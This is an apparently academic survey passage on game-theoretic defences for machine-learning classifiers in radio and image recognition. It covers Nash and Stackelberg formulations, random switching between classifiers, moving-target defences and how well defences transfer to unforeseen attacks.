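The 2026 study *6G Sensing Security* directly compares Nash and Stackelberg play, but neither player is the attacker. Two base stations serve four receivers, one of which sends false reports about its channel to draw the beam towards itself. The researchers simulated the radio paths in central Dortmund at 28 GHz. Each of the six antennas had 25 possible beam angles, giving about 244 million combinations.

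The system starts with a 25% belief that any given receiver is the attacker. It updates these beliefs when the network's total capacity differs from what it predicted. The base stations choose beams to maximise

$$U=\sum_j(1-P_j)\,C_j-\beta\sum_jP_jC_j,$$

where $C_j$ is the capacity of receiver $j$, $P_j$ is the belief that it is the attacker, and $\beta$ is the penalty for serving an attacker. In the Nash version, each base station repeatedly responds to the other's current beam. In the Stackelberg version, the station that serves more users chooses first and anticipates the other's response.

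These versions produced the detection accuracies given earlier, 69.41% for Stackelberg play and 38.38% for Nash play. In the run shown in the paper, the belief in the true attacker rose above 0.9 with a leader but was still below 0.5 after 500 rounds without one. The paper's explanation is that uncoordinated stations interfere with each other, so the system cannot tell whether the attacker or the other station caused a drop in capacity.

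If both stations maximise the same sum, as the formula suggests, a leader that correctly predicts the follower's response finds the best combination of beams for the pair. Stations that take turns responding to each other can settle on a worse one. The gap in accuracy then measures the value of coordination between two defenders. It doesn't show that a defender gains by committing before an attacker moves, because the attacker doesn't respond to either version of the game.

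### From power levels to network weights

The power-control game has an exact solution because the leader chooses only one number and has a formula for the follower's best response. A defender choosing a neural network's weights must set roughly 30,000 numbers even for the small network in Sagduyu's game, and has no formula for the most damaging perturbation or for the surrogate that an adversary will train. Adding a reflecting surface to the power-control game was enough to replace the exact solution with a local search, even though the jammer's response was still known exactly.

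Deliberate errors fall between these cases. The defender chooses one number, but the payoffs must be measured experimentally, because nobody can calculate how well an adversary's surrogate will predict after training on corrupted labels. Each point on the reward curve requires training a new surrogate, and the curve holds only for the traffic, channel and type of surrogate in the experiment. In Sagduyu's game, the surrogate has the same architecture as the transmitter's classifier and receives signals at the same SNR. A different surrogate would change the payoffs and, in general, the equilibrium.

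In the experiments by Erpek and colleagues, the best error rate was 20% against the learning jammer and zero against the other two. A defender that solved the game only for the learning jammer would therefore use the wrong error rate whenever it faced one of the others. It could include all three in the game, but it would need to measure its throughput against each and either estimate how likely each one is or plan for the worst case.

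Such measurements are feasible when the defender has only a few options, and an option can be more complex than an error rate. For example, a defender could train several classifiers in advance, measure how each performs against each attack on a list, and use the resulting table of payoffs to decide how often to use each one. The classifiers' weights stay fixed while the defender solves the game, so it has to find only one probability for each classifier.

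## Switching between classifiers at random

A defender with several trained classifiers can pick one at random for each input, using fixed probabilities. The attacker may know every classifier and every probability, but must choose its perturbation before learning which classifier will be used. Most research on such mixtures comes from image recognition.

### A mixture and its worst case

Let $a_{n,u}$ be the accuracy of classifier $n$ under attack $u$, and let $x_n$ be the probability of using that classifier. Against a fixed list of attacks, the mixture guarantees an accuracy of

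$$\min_u\ \sum_n x_n\,a_{n,u}.$$

A single classifier's guaranteed accuracy is its accuracy under the attack that hurts it most. The best mixture guarantees at least as much accuracy as the best single classifier, because the defender can always put all the probability on that classifier. Mixing helps when no single attack works well enough against all the classifiers. An attack that holds every classifier to 20% accuracy or less also holds every mixture to 20% or less.

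Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of the inputs are at $x=0$ with the label −1, and the other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack, because the attacker can move the positive inputs to 0 and the negative inputs to wherever the classifier outputs +1.

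A defender that uses each classifier half of the time errs on only three quarters of the inputs. The positive inputs still fool both classifiers once they are at 0, but moving a negative input left or right fools only one. The attacker has to randomise too, because if it always moved the negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the left-hand classifier and err on only half of all inputs.

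The defender in this example can use only two classifiers. A classifier that always outputs −1 is wrong on half of the inputs whatever the attacker does, so it has a lower error rate than the mixture. Randomising between weak classifiers can therefore be worse than finding a better one.

### Why deterministic play does not settle

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that a game of this kind has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises. They assumed two labels, either of which can occur anywhere in the input space, and a classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function. The attacker knows the classifier and the distribution of inputs, and can move each input by at most $\epsilon$. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus a small penalty for either the share of inputs moved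 or the average distance.

Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs it can push across the decision boundary. It therefore moves every positive input out of the strip within $\epsilon$ of the boundary where the classifier outputs +1, so only negative inputs remain there. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip as −1. This shifts the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one against the new classifier. So there is no pair of classifier and attack in which each is a best response to the other.

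The penalty is essential to the proof because without it the attacker loses nothing by making pointless moves. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, where the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary. The best boundary does not move, so a pure equilibrium exists.

They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' proof that a defender who commits first has a best network, one that minimises the worst-case loss. But a defender who could change that network after seeing the attack would do so.

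Pinot and colleagues also proved that a mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier $h_1$ in their game. Let $h_2$ be the defender's best response to the strongest attack on $h_1$. A mixture that uses $h_1$ most of the time and $h_2$ otherwise has a strictly lower worst-case risk than $h_1$ alone, though the theorem does not quantify the reduction.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the first network was trained adversarially, and the second was trained normally on images perturbed to fool the first. The mixture used the second network 20% of the time. It was 55% accurate under a PGD attack designed for the mixture, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone. On clean images, the mixture was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for the single network. The attack search is approximate, so both accuracies under attack are upper limits on worst-case accuracy.

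### Equilibria in mixed strategies

Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let both players randomise. The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers $\theta$. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of altered inputs that it can produce by moving each original input by at most $\epsilon$, without changing its true label. They proved that

$$\inf_\mu\ \max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]=\max_Q\ \inf_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

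The loss $\ell$ must lie between zero and a fixed maximum and be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning it cannot jump up as the attacker moves the input away from a point. For two labels, the error rate of a continuous network meets this condition if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

Because the average loss is linear in each player's distribution and the attacker's set of distributions is convex and compact, the minimax theorem extends from finite games to this one. The attacker has an optimal strategy, and the defender can get as close as it likes to the best possible guarantee, so approximate equilibria always exist. If the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium also exists.

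Since the two sides of the equation are equal, the defender loses nothing by announcing its probabilities. Computing the best attack on a mixture is another matter, because the problem is generally NP-hard. Meunier and colleagues find good probabilities for $L$ classifiers by repeatedly attacking the current mixture and shifting probability away from the classifiers that do badly. If each attack search has an error of at most $\delta$ and the loss is at most $M$, the best mixture after $T$ rounds is within

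$$2\delta+2M\sqrt{\frac{L}{T}}$$

of the optimum on the training data. With four classifiers and a maximum loss of 1, 10,000 rounds reduce the second term to 0.04. More rounds do nothing about the first term, so a poor attack search limits the guarantee permanently.

On CIFAR-10, they trained up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture. Their mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point, a much smaller gain than Pinot and colleagues found. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They caution that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

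### A Stackelberg game with two kinds of user

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) uses an explicit Stackelberg game to set the probability of using each of several image classifiers. This is a moving target defence, which keeps changing a system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. The defender leads by committing to the probabilities, and the follower is either a legitimate user or an adversary. The game is Bayesian because the defender knows only how likely each type of follower is.

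If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from adversaries, the defender solves

$$\max_x\ \Big[\alpha\,\min_u\sum_n x_n\,a_{n,u}+(1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n\,c_n\Big],$$

where $c_n$ is the accuracy of network $n$ on clean images. The legitimate user always submits an ordinary image, so only the adversary responds to the commitment. The adversary's payoff is the share of images that it gets misclassified, so its interests are directly opposed to the defender's. The defender's Stackelberg strategy is therefore also a Nash strategy, as in the spam-filtering game of Dritsoula and colleagues.

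The payoffs for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, come from *Universal adversarial perturbations* by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016). They computed one universal perturbation for each of six networks by going through a set of images and adding the smallest change that altered the network's label for each image. After each addition, they brought the perturbation back within a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel. They then tested each perturbation on all six networks.

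*MTDeep* reproduces these results with rows and columns swapped. For two of the networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet, the correct entries are:

| Network in use | Perturbation made for VGG-F | Perturbation made for CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 6.3% | 26.0% |
| CaffeNet | 28.2% | 6.7% |

The game treats these figures as accuracies, although they are really the shares of images whose label did not change. If the defender uses VGG-F with probability $p$, the two perturbations leave it with equal accuracy when

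$$6.3p+28.2(1-p)=26.0p+6.7(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{21.5}{41.2}\approx0.522.$$

The mixture then guarantees 16.8%, compared with 6.3% for VGG-F alone and 6.7% for CaffeNet alone. The swapped entries give the same guarantee but a probability of 0.468, which is how often the attacker should use the perturbation made for VGG-F. A defender that used VGG-F with that probability would be guaranteed only 15.7%.

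The defender's best strategy also depends on the share of inputs that come from legitimate users. On clean images, VGG-F is 92.9% accurate and CaffeNet 83.6%, so using CaffeNet lowers accuracy for these users. If adversaries send less than about 30% of the inputs, the defender should always use VGG-F. Above that share, it should use the mixture, which is 88.5% accurate on clean images.

When all six networks are available and every input comes from an adversary, Sengupta and colleagues report an accuracy of 42%. With the correct entries, their probabilities guarantee only about 35%. Solving the corrected game gives 41%, using GoogLeNet 42% of the time, ResNet-152 29%, CaffeNet 25% and VGG-19 4%. The best single network, VGG-19, guarantees 22%. The swap therefore led to the wrong probabilities but hardly changed the possible gain from switching.

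The attacker in this game can choose only among six ready-made perturbations, each computed against a single network. It cannot build a perturbation against several networks at once, as a real attacker with full knowledge would try to do.

Retraining VGG-F also did better than mixing it with CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images with universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. That left 23.8% unchanged, a higher figure than the two-network mixture's 16.8%, although *MTDeep* describes adversarial training as ineffective against these attacks.

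The choice of probabilities matters too. In another experiment, Sengupta and colleagues mixed three adversarially trained networks that recognise handwritten digits. With equal probabilities, the mixture had a worst-case accuracy of about 77%, less than the 80% of the best network alone. Their payoffs imply that using the best network 60% of the time and one of the others 40% of the time would guarantee 84%. But they ran the most damaging attack on only 20 images, so one image changes a network's accuracy under that attack by five percentage points.

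### The gain depends on weak attack transfer

Suppose each of two networks has accuracy $a$ under the perturbation made for it and $b$ under the one made for the other. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average accuracy of $(a+b)/2$, a gain of $(b-a)/2$ over either network alone. If attacks transfer perfectly, $b$ equals $a$ and there is no gain. Adding more networks with the same pattern brings the guarantee closer to $b$, but never above it.

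The corrected ImageNet results show the effect. For each pair below, the attacker can use the two perturbations made for those networks:

| Pair | Labels changed by own perturbation | Labels changed by the other's | Better network alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 78% | 73–74% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| VGG-F and CaffeNet | 93–94% | 72–74% | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 79–84% | 46–51% | 21.1% | 35.3% |

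VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, so mixing them gains only two points. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 differ more, and mixing them gains fourteen.

Sengupta and colleagues measure weak transfer by what they call differential immunity. Under attack $u$, the most affected network misclassifies $e_u^{\text{high}}$ percent of images and the least affected one $e_u^{\text{low}}$ percent. Differential immunity is then

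$$\min_u\left[1-\frac{e_u^{\text{low}}}{1+e_u^{\text{high}}}\right].$$

A value near 1 means that every attack fails against at least one network. Three ordinary networks for handwritten digits scored 0.29, despite having different architectures (convolutional, recurrent and plain multilayer). The measure depends only on the most and least affected networks for each attack. Five near-copies and one different network can therefore score as well as six different ones, although the two mixtures may give very different protection.

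Attacks also transfer better between some radio classifiers than others. In the LoRa experiments of Ma and colleagues, attacks transferred so well between two recurrent designs that switching between them at random would add almost no protection, but they transferred less well from a recurrent to a convolutional network. Networks that receive the signal in different forms, such as raw samples and spectra, may also make a useful pair.

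### Mixing whole defences

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between image classifiers with different defences. The classifiers included adversarially trained networks, networks that apply random transformations to each image, and networks whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses. The team took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all the defences classified correctly, ran the strongest available attack on each defence, and tested the resulting images on the others.

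The share of adversarial images that transferred from one defence to another varied widely. Two adversarially trained networks correctly classified more than 99% of the images made to fool a defence with one random transformation. But that defence correctly classified only 18.6% of the images made to fool a version with ten. In an earlier version of the work, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an average of 21.62% of the perturbed images transferred between eight defences.

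Mahmood and colleagues then formulated a zero-sum Nash game. The defender chooses one or more classifiers, which vote on the label. The attacker has 64 attacks for CIFAR-10 and 25 for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Some of these attacks target one defence and others target a pair. The team measured the accuracy $R_{d,a}$ of each defence $d$ under each attack $a$ on 800 images, then chose the probabilities $\lambda_d$ with a linear program:

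$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\ r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d\lambda_d R_{d,a}\ge r\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_d\lambda_d=1,\quad \lambda_d\ge0.$$

The result was tested on 200 other images. A defender can add a new defence or attack to the game by measuring another row or column of payoffs.

The best single defence on CIFAR-10, a network trained with extra images from an image generator, classified 70% of attacked images correctly. The best mixture reached 88%, but it could reject an image if the vote was tied, and a rejection counted as a successful defence. The mixture's accuracy on clean images was 7.2 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, the reported gain under attack was 27 points.

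Much of this gain appears to come from the option to reject. On Tiny ImageNet, the average of clean and attacked accuracy was 47.25% for the best single defence, 49.30% for the best mixture without rejection and 56.60% for the best mixture with rejection. In the 2022 version, mixing without rejection gave larger gains, from 45% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and from 11% to 24.5% on Tiny ImageNet, but the defences did not include the network trained on generated images.

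In radio, whether rejecting a packet counts as a successful defence depends on the attacker's goal. Rejecting a suspicious packet stops an impersonator, but an attacker that wants to lock out a legitimate device succeeds if the receiver rejects that device's packets.

The linear program also assumes that the attacker chooses one attack for all images. Suppose that one attack fools the defender on the first of two images and another on the second. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker that picks the right attack for each image succeeds every time. For this stronger attacker, the team solved

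$$\min_\lambda\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_a\Big[1-\sum_d\lambda_d R^{\,i}_{d,a}\Big],$$

where $R^{\,i}_{d,a}$ is the probability that defence $d$ classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$. The maximum is now inside the average. The problem is no longer zero-sum bookkeeping on a single table, but it is still convex in $\lambda$.

Against this attacker, the average of clean and attacked accuracy for the best mixture with rejection fell to 76% on CIFAR-10 and 46.75% on Tiny ImageNet. It still beat the mixtures with equal probabilities on both datasets, but none of the optimised mixtures without rejection beat them on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison did not include single defences, so it does not show that a mixture beats the best single defence against an attacker that adapts to each image.

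### A changing mask for radio signals

*Deep Learning Models as Moving Targets to Counter Modulation Classification Attacks* (Hoque and Rahbari, 2024) applies a moving target defence to radio. The transmitter perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier mistakes its modulation for another. The combination of neural network and attack algorithm (such as PGD) used to create the perturbation changes over time. The study formulates neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg game.

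The transmitter and the intended receiver share a secret pool of five networks and five algorithms, which gives 25 pairs. The transmitter sends the current pair's number unencrypted in the preamble or header, which takes five bits. The receiver looks up the pair, removes the perturbation and decodes the message. In simulations with BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, the bit error rate was nearly the same as without masking. The simulations included noise but not fading, which would also distort the perturbation.

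The eavesdropper knows the general method but not the contents of the pool. It failed at first against a single fixed pair, improved with a convolutional network, and reached 100% accuracy after adding a second layer and training on perturbed signals. Its accuracy against the changing pairs rose only from 38% to about 40% over four attempts, compared with 25% for guessing.

The system had moved to a new pair before each attempt, so the eavesdropper was always training for a pair that was no longer in use. A more patient eavesdropper could record signals from many pairs, sort them by their unencrypted numbers, and train a classifier for each pair or one for all of them. Hoque and Rahbari did not report testing such an attacker, and rely on replacing the whole pool from time to time. They describe the eavesdropper's work as growing cubically because they multiply the number of networks, the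 number of algorithms and the time needed to break one pair. For their pool, that is 25 times the work of breaking a fixed defence.

The defence also doesn't compute equilibrium probabilities for using each pair. Its selector draws pairs at random, scores them and keeps the best, while a separate random process decides when to switch. If the scores are stable, a selector that draws enough of the 25 pairs will choose the same one nearly every time, so a more thorough search makes the defence more predictable. An equilibrium strategy would sometimes use a lower-scoring pair to keep the eavesdropper uncertain. The measured protection comes from keeping the pool secret and switching often.

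### When the attacker can observe the choice

One objection to random switching is that an attacker may find out which classifier is in use. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) estimated how much security an image classifier loses when an attacker learns only whether it has a defence such as adversarial training. They tested nine attacks that rely on surrogate models.

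Attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Without an attack, defended networks for CIFAR-10 misclassified 12.28% of images. VNI-FGSM, an iterative relative of FGSM, raised this to 15.68% with an undefended surrogate and to 29.47% with a defended one. Weak transfer in an experiment may therefore mean only that the attacker used the wrong kind of surrogate.

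For the same attack on ImageNet, the average error rates were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the Nash game, the defender uses an undefended network 21.5% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. In the Stackelberg game, the defender must commit to one type of network and reveal it. The defender chooses a defended network, the attacker matches that choice, and the error rate is 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, transparency raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases, and did not raise it in the other seven.

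This increase in error occurs because Fenaux and colleagues do not let the defender randomise when it moves first. If the defender announced that it used an undefended network 21.5% of the time but kept each choice secret, the error rate would stay at 36.07%, because the game is zero-sum. The study therefore measures the effect of revealing which network is used, rather than the probability of using each.

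If an attacker knew whether VGG-F or CaffeNet would classify each image, it would always use the perturbation made for that network. This would reduce the mixture's accuracy from 16.8% to 6.5%, eliminating the entire benefit of mixing. The loss is small here because mixing gained little. An attacker could infer a radio receiver's choice of classifier from differences in processing time or power use.

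An attacker that can try again may not need to know which classifier the receiver has chosen. If an impersonator fools the classifier half the time and the receiver picks a new one at random for each attempt, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 87.5%. Keeping the same classifier for a whole session prevents this, but gives the attacker more time to work out which one it is.

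## What it means for a defence to transfer

Solving a game prepares the defender for the attacks that the model allows, called the attack set. A defence transfers if it still helps against other attacks or under other conditions. It may transfer in some respects but not others. Defence transfer is easy to confuse with attack transfer.

### Attack transfer and defence transfer

A defence transfers when a classifier defended against one attack also resists others. Attack transfer is different: a perturbation made for one classifier also fools others. Ma and colleagues measured attack transfer and found that perturbations made for one recurrent network usually fooled another. Their figures do not show whether a network trained to resist one attack would also resist a different one.

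*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) defines the extreme case of each property. A transferable attack fools every defender within some compute limit, and none of them can tell its inputs from ordinary ones. An adversarial defence is a single published model that, against every attacker within some limit, either answers mostly correctly or flags the inputs as unusual.

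If no transferable attack exists, every attack fails against some defender, but it may be a different defender each time, so there may still be no defence that stops every attack. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way, since no move beats all the others and every move loses to one of them. For learnable classification tasks, Gluch and colleagues proved that at least one of the two, a transferable attack or a defence that stops every attack, exists if the side that has to beat every opponent has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. The theorem does not establish which one exists for a given radio classifier.

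### Measuring what remains of the benefit

Let $A_D(u)$ be the accuracy of the defended classifier under condition $u$, and $A_0(u)$ that of the undefended one. If $u_0$ is the condition that the defender planned for, the share of the benefit retained under $u$ is

$$T(u)=\frac{A_D(u)-A_0(u)}{A_D(u_0)-A_0(u_0)}.$$

A share of 100% means full transfer, and a negative share means the defence does harm. The same formula applies to throughput. In the jamming simulations of Erpek and colleagues, which involved no game, reversing 20% of decisions raised throughput by 0.166 against the jammer that learns. It lowered throughput by 0.020 against the sensing-based jammer and by 0.077 against the random one, so the retained shares are −12% and −46%.

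The share can mislead on its own. If a weak new attack leaves the undefended classifier at 70% accuracy and the defended one at 75%, the defence adds only five points, so the share may be low even though 75% may be good enough. Experimenters should therefore report both accuracies along with the share.

They should also report the cost on clean signals, $C=A_0(\text{clean})-A_D(\text{clean})$. If the defence adds $B$ to accuracy under attack, and a share $q$ of the inputs come from an attacker, it raises overall accuracy only if

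$$q>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The Stackelberg classifier for network traffic had a benefit of 0.553 on manipulated flows and a loss of 0.031 on clean ones, so it helps overall once senders manipulate more than 5.3% of flows. If only a tenth of the benefit transferred to a new kind of manipulation, that threshold would rise to 36%.

### Four things that can change

An attacker or an environment can depart from the defender's model in four respects, and each needs its own test.

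| What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Attack method or budget | Lowest accuracy over attacks left out of the design, and accuracy as the perturbation's power rises |
| Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy when the attacker has the full model, a surrogate, or a fixed number of queries |
| Channel or data | Accuracy under attack on new channels, noise levels, devices and days, and how often it drops below a required minimum |
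| Attacker's goal | Success rate for the new goal, such as impersonation, a backdoor or lost throughput |

Research on image classifiers has mostly examined new attack methods and budgets, and its terms are ambiguous. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) notes that some researchers use "unforeseen" for attacks stronger than those in training, while others use it for any attack left out of training. The difference matters because a defence may cope with a new attack method at the old power but fail when the power doubles.

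Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a varied set of attacks on ImageNet classifiers, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports a more mixed result for adversarially trained image networks. Accuracy could fall drastically when the perturbation was larger or its size was measured differently, but it fell only slightly under attacks that limited the sum of all pixel changes, even though training had not included them.

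A change of channel can be equivalent to a change of budget, as in the earlier linear example. New channels also make an undefended classifier less accurate, so $A_0$ needs to be measured again in each new setting. Otherwise, ordinary loss of accuracy on unfamiliar signals would look like a failure of the defence.

If the attacker's goal changes, the defence may need to be measured differently. A poisoner changes the training data, so the defender needs to compare classifiers trained with and without the poison. A classifier with a backdoor can remain accurate on ordinary signals even if the trigger works every time, so the defender also needs to measure how often the trigger works.

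### What an exact min-max defence guarantees

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the attack set and $L(\theta,a)$ the average loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$ under attack $a$. An exact min-max defence uses weights $\theta^*$ that achieve

$$v=\min_\theta\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}L(\theta,a),$$

where $v$ is the value of the game when the defender commits first. For every attack $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$L(\theta^*,a)\le\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}L(\theta^*,a')=v.$$

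The inequality holds because $a$ is one of the attacks in the maximum, and the equality holds because $\theta^*$ achieves the minimum. The defender does not need to know which attack in the set the attacker will use.

If the loss is the error rate, accuracy is at least $1-v$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gives a weaker bound. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, so the error rate is at most $v/\ln 2$. If $v$ is 0.2, the error rate could be as high as 29%, and if $v$ is above 0.69, the bound guarantees nothing about accuracy.

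Some kinds of transfer are automatic, because a subset of an attack set cannot contain a worse attack than the full set does. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every perturbation up to a given power, it includes any that an attacker could compute from a surrogate alone, so a guarantee against white-box attacks also covers black-box attacks of the same power. The guarantee also limits impersonation by evasion, since every successful impersonation is a classification error. The reverse doesn't hold in either case.

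The guarantee does not bound the loss $L(\theta^*,b)$ under an attack $b$ outside the set, because the calculation of $\theta^*$ and $v$ does not use that loss. Suppose classifier A has a worst-case error rate of 10% within the set and classifier B has 20%. The defender chooses A, even if $b$ makes A fail on 90% of inputs and B on 30%. To extend the guarantee to $b$, the defender needs a further assumption, for example that the loss under $b$ exceeds the loss under some attack in the set by at most $\kappa$. The bound then becomes $v+\kappa$.

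Approximate training weakens the guarantee inside the set too. Suppose the attack search always comes within $\delta$ of the greatest loss, and the weights $\hat\theta$ come within $\varepsilon$ of minimising the loss that the search finds. Then

$$L(\hat\theta,a)\le v+\delta+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }a\in\mathcal{A}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training of a deep network does not bound either error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review of Bayesian approaches, mentions the argument that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, but cites evidence that defending against PGD is not enough. Finite training data add another error, because the bound applies to the signals in the training set and the receiver will process new ones.

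### A commitment at the edge of failure

A defence that works by deterrence also depends on the attacker's payoffs. In the throughput example, the transmitter defends with probability $p$ and an attack costs the attacker $c$. An attack lowers average throughput by $0.41-0.36p$, so the attacker stays silent only if

$$p\ge\frac{0.41-c}{0.36}.$$

The transmitter assumed a cost of 0.10 and committed to 31/36, or about 0.861. If the true cost is 0.08, it needs at least 0.917:

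| Probability of defending | Throughput if $c=0.10$ | Throughput if $c=0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.861 | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| 0.92 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The attacker's methods, power and knowledge are the same in both columns. An error of 0.02 in one payoff lowers the transmitter's throughput by 0.100, because its optimal commitment is exactly at the point where deterrence fails. Defending slightly more often removes that risk and lowers throughput by 0.009.

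*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows that in many games the leader loses little by allowing for a small margin. It analyses the robust approach mentioned earlier, in which the leader plans for the most harmful response within $\delta$ of the follower's best. Under the mild condition that, for each response, some commitment makes it the follower's clear favourite, the loss compared with the ordinary Stackelberg payoff is at most proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. In the throughput example, the loss is about $0.44\delta$. The robust commitment is much harder to compute than an ordinary one, because even approximating it closely is NP-hard.

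The cliff in the example is typical of mixed commitments. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that it occurs when the optimal commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps as the follower switches between responses that are equally good for the follower. Zero-sum games have no such jump, because those responses are also equally bad for the leader. Bulinski and colleagues found that negligible jumps are rare when the leader's payoffs are uniformly random between $-W$ and $W$. For large $W$, the chance of a mixed optimum with a jump of at most $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$.

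In the jamming game of D'Oro and colleagues, a node that is too cautious can lose most of its payoff. As in the throughput example, the node's best commitment is the point at which the jammer stops. But this jammer can shorten its signal gradually, so a node that falls short of the threshold loses only a little. The node had to guess the weight that the jammer places on energy, with possible values from $10^5$ to $10^9$. When it guessed the average or highest value, it kept more than 75% of the payoff it would have had with full knowledge. It kept very little when it guessed the lowest value, which corresponds to the most persistent jammer, because deterring such a jammer requires extremely long silences. The right safety margin depends on how sharply the payoff falls on each side of the threshold.

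### A prior over attacker types

A Bayesian Stackelberg game, like the one in *MTDeep*, assigns a probability $\mu_t$ to each type $t$ of follower. Each type responds in its own best way, $j_t(x)$, to the leader's mixed strategy $x$, and the leader solves

$$\max_x\sum_t\mu_t\,u_L^t\big(x,j_t(x)\big).$$

Suppose the attack cost in the throughput example is 0.08 with probability $\pi$ and 0.10 otherwise. Committing to 0.861 deters only the attacker with the higher cost and gives an average of $0.322-0.1\pi$. Committing to 0.917 deters both and gives 0.313. The transmitter should therefore commit to 0.917 once $\pi$ exceeds about 9%.

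Finding the best commitment gets harder as games grow, and is NP-hard in general. The obvious method treats every combination of the types' actions as a single action, which gives 9.8 million combinations for ten types with five actions each. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) avoids this by giving each type its own variables within one mixed-integer linear program, so the same example needs only 50 yes-or-no choices. The algorithm was central to a scheduling system then being tested at Los Angeles International Airport.

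Jia and colleagues recommend Bayesian games for jamming, where a user may know only the distribution of a jammer's channel gains. *EI-MTD* (2020) applies a Bayesian game to image classifiers on edge devices. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoff and may use any two-label classifier. Randomising over all these classifiers is then equivalent to using a single classifier that flags each input with a set probability, which makes the problem much smaller.

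*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) tests a mixture of an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against a weak and a strong PGD attacker. For the VGG13 design, the mixture's accuracy ranged from 38.1% to 43.8% depending on the prior probability of each attacker, and it rose noticeably only when the weak attacker's probability was at least 60%. The experiment is weak evidence for the method. The retrained VGG13 network correctly labelled only 17.9% of clean images, compared with about 85% for good adversarial training on the same dataset, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which attack produced some of the figures.

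The main weakness of Bayesian models is the prior. A transmitter that puts $\pi$ at 5% commits to 0.861 and expects a throughput of 0.317. If it meets the attacker with the lower cost, throughput is 0.222. Attackers also decide when to appear, so past frequencies may be a poor guide, and an attacker type missing from the prior has no influence on the commitment. Meta-Stackelberg learning starts from a prior and then adapts to the attacker it meets.

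### An attacker that makes mistakes

Quantal response replaces the follower's best response with a random choice that favours better options. If option $j$ is worth $U_j(x)$ to the attacker, its probability is

$$\sigma_j(x)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k(x)}},$$

and the leader chooses $x$ to maximise $\sum_j\sigma_j(x)\,u_L(x,j)$. At $\lambda=0$ the attacker chooses completely at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its choice approaches a best response.

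When the transmitter commits to defending with probability 31/36 and the attack cost is 0.10, the attacker gets the same payoff from attacking as from staying silent. A quantal attacker therefore attacks in half of all slots, however large $\lambda$ is, and throughput is 0.272, below the Nash result of 0.278. If $\lambda=100$, the attacker picks an option whose payoff is 0.01 lower about 37% as often as the better one. The transmitter then does best to defend about 94% of the time, which gives a throughput of 0.306.

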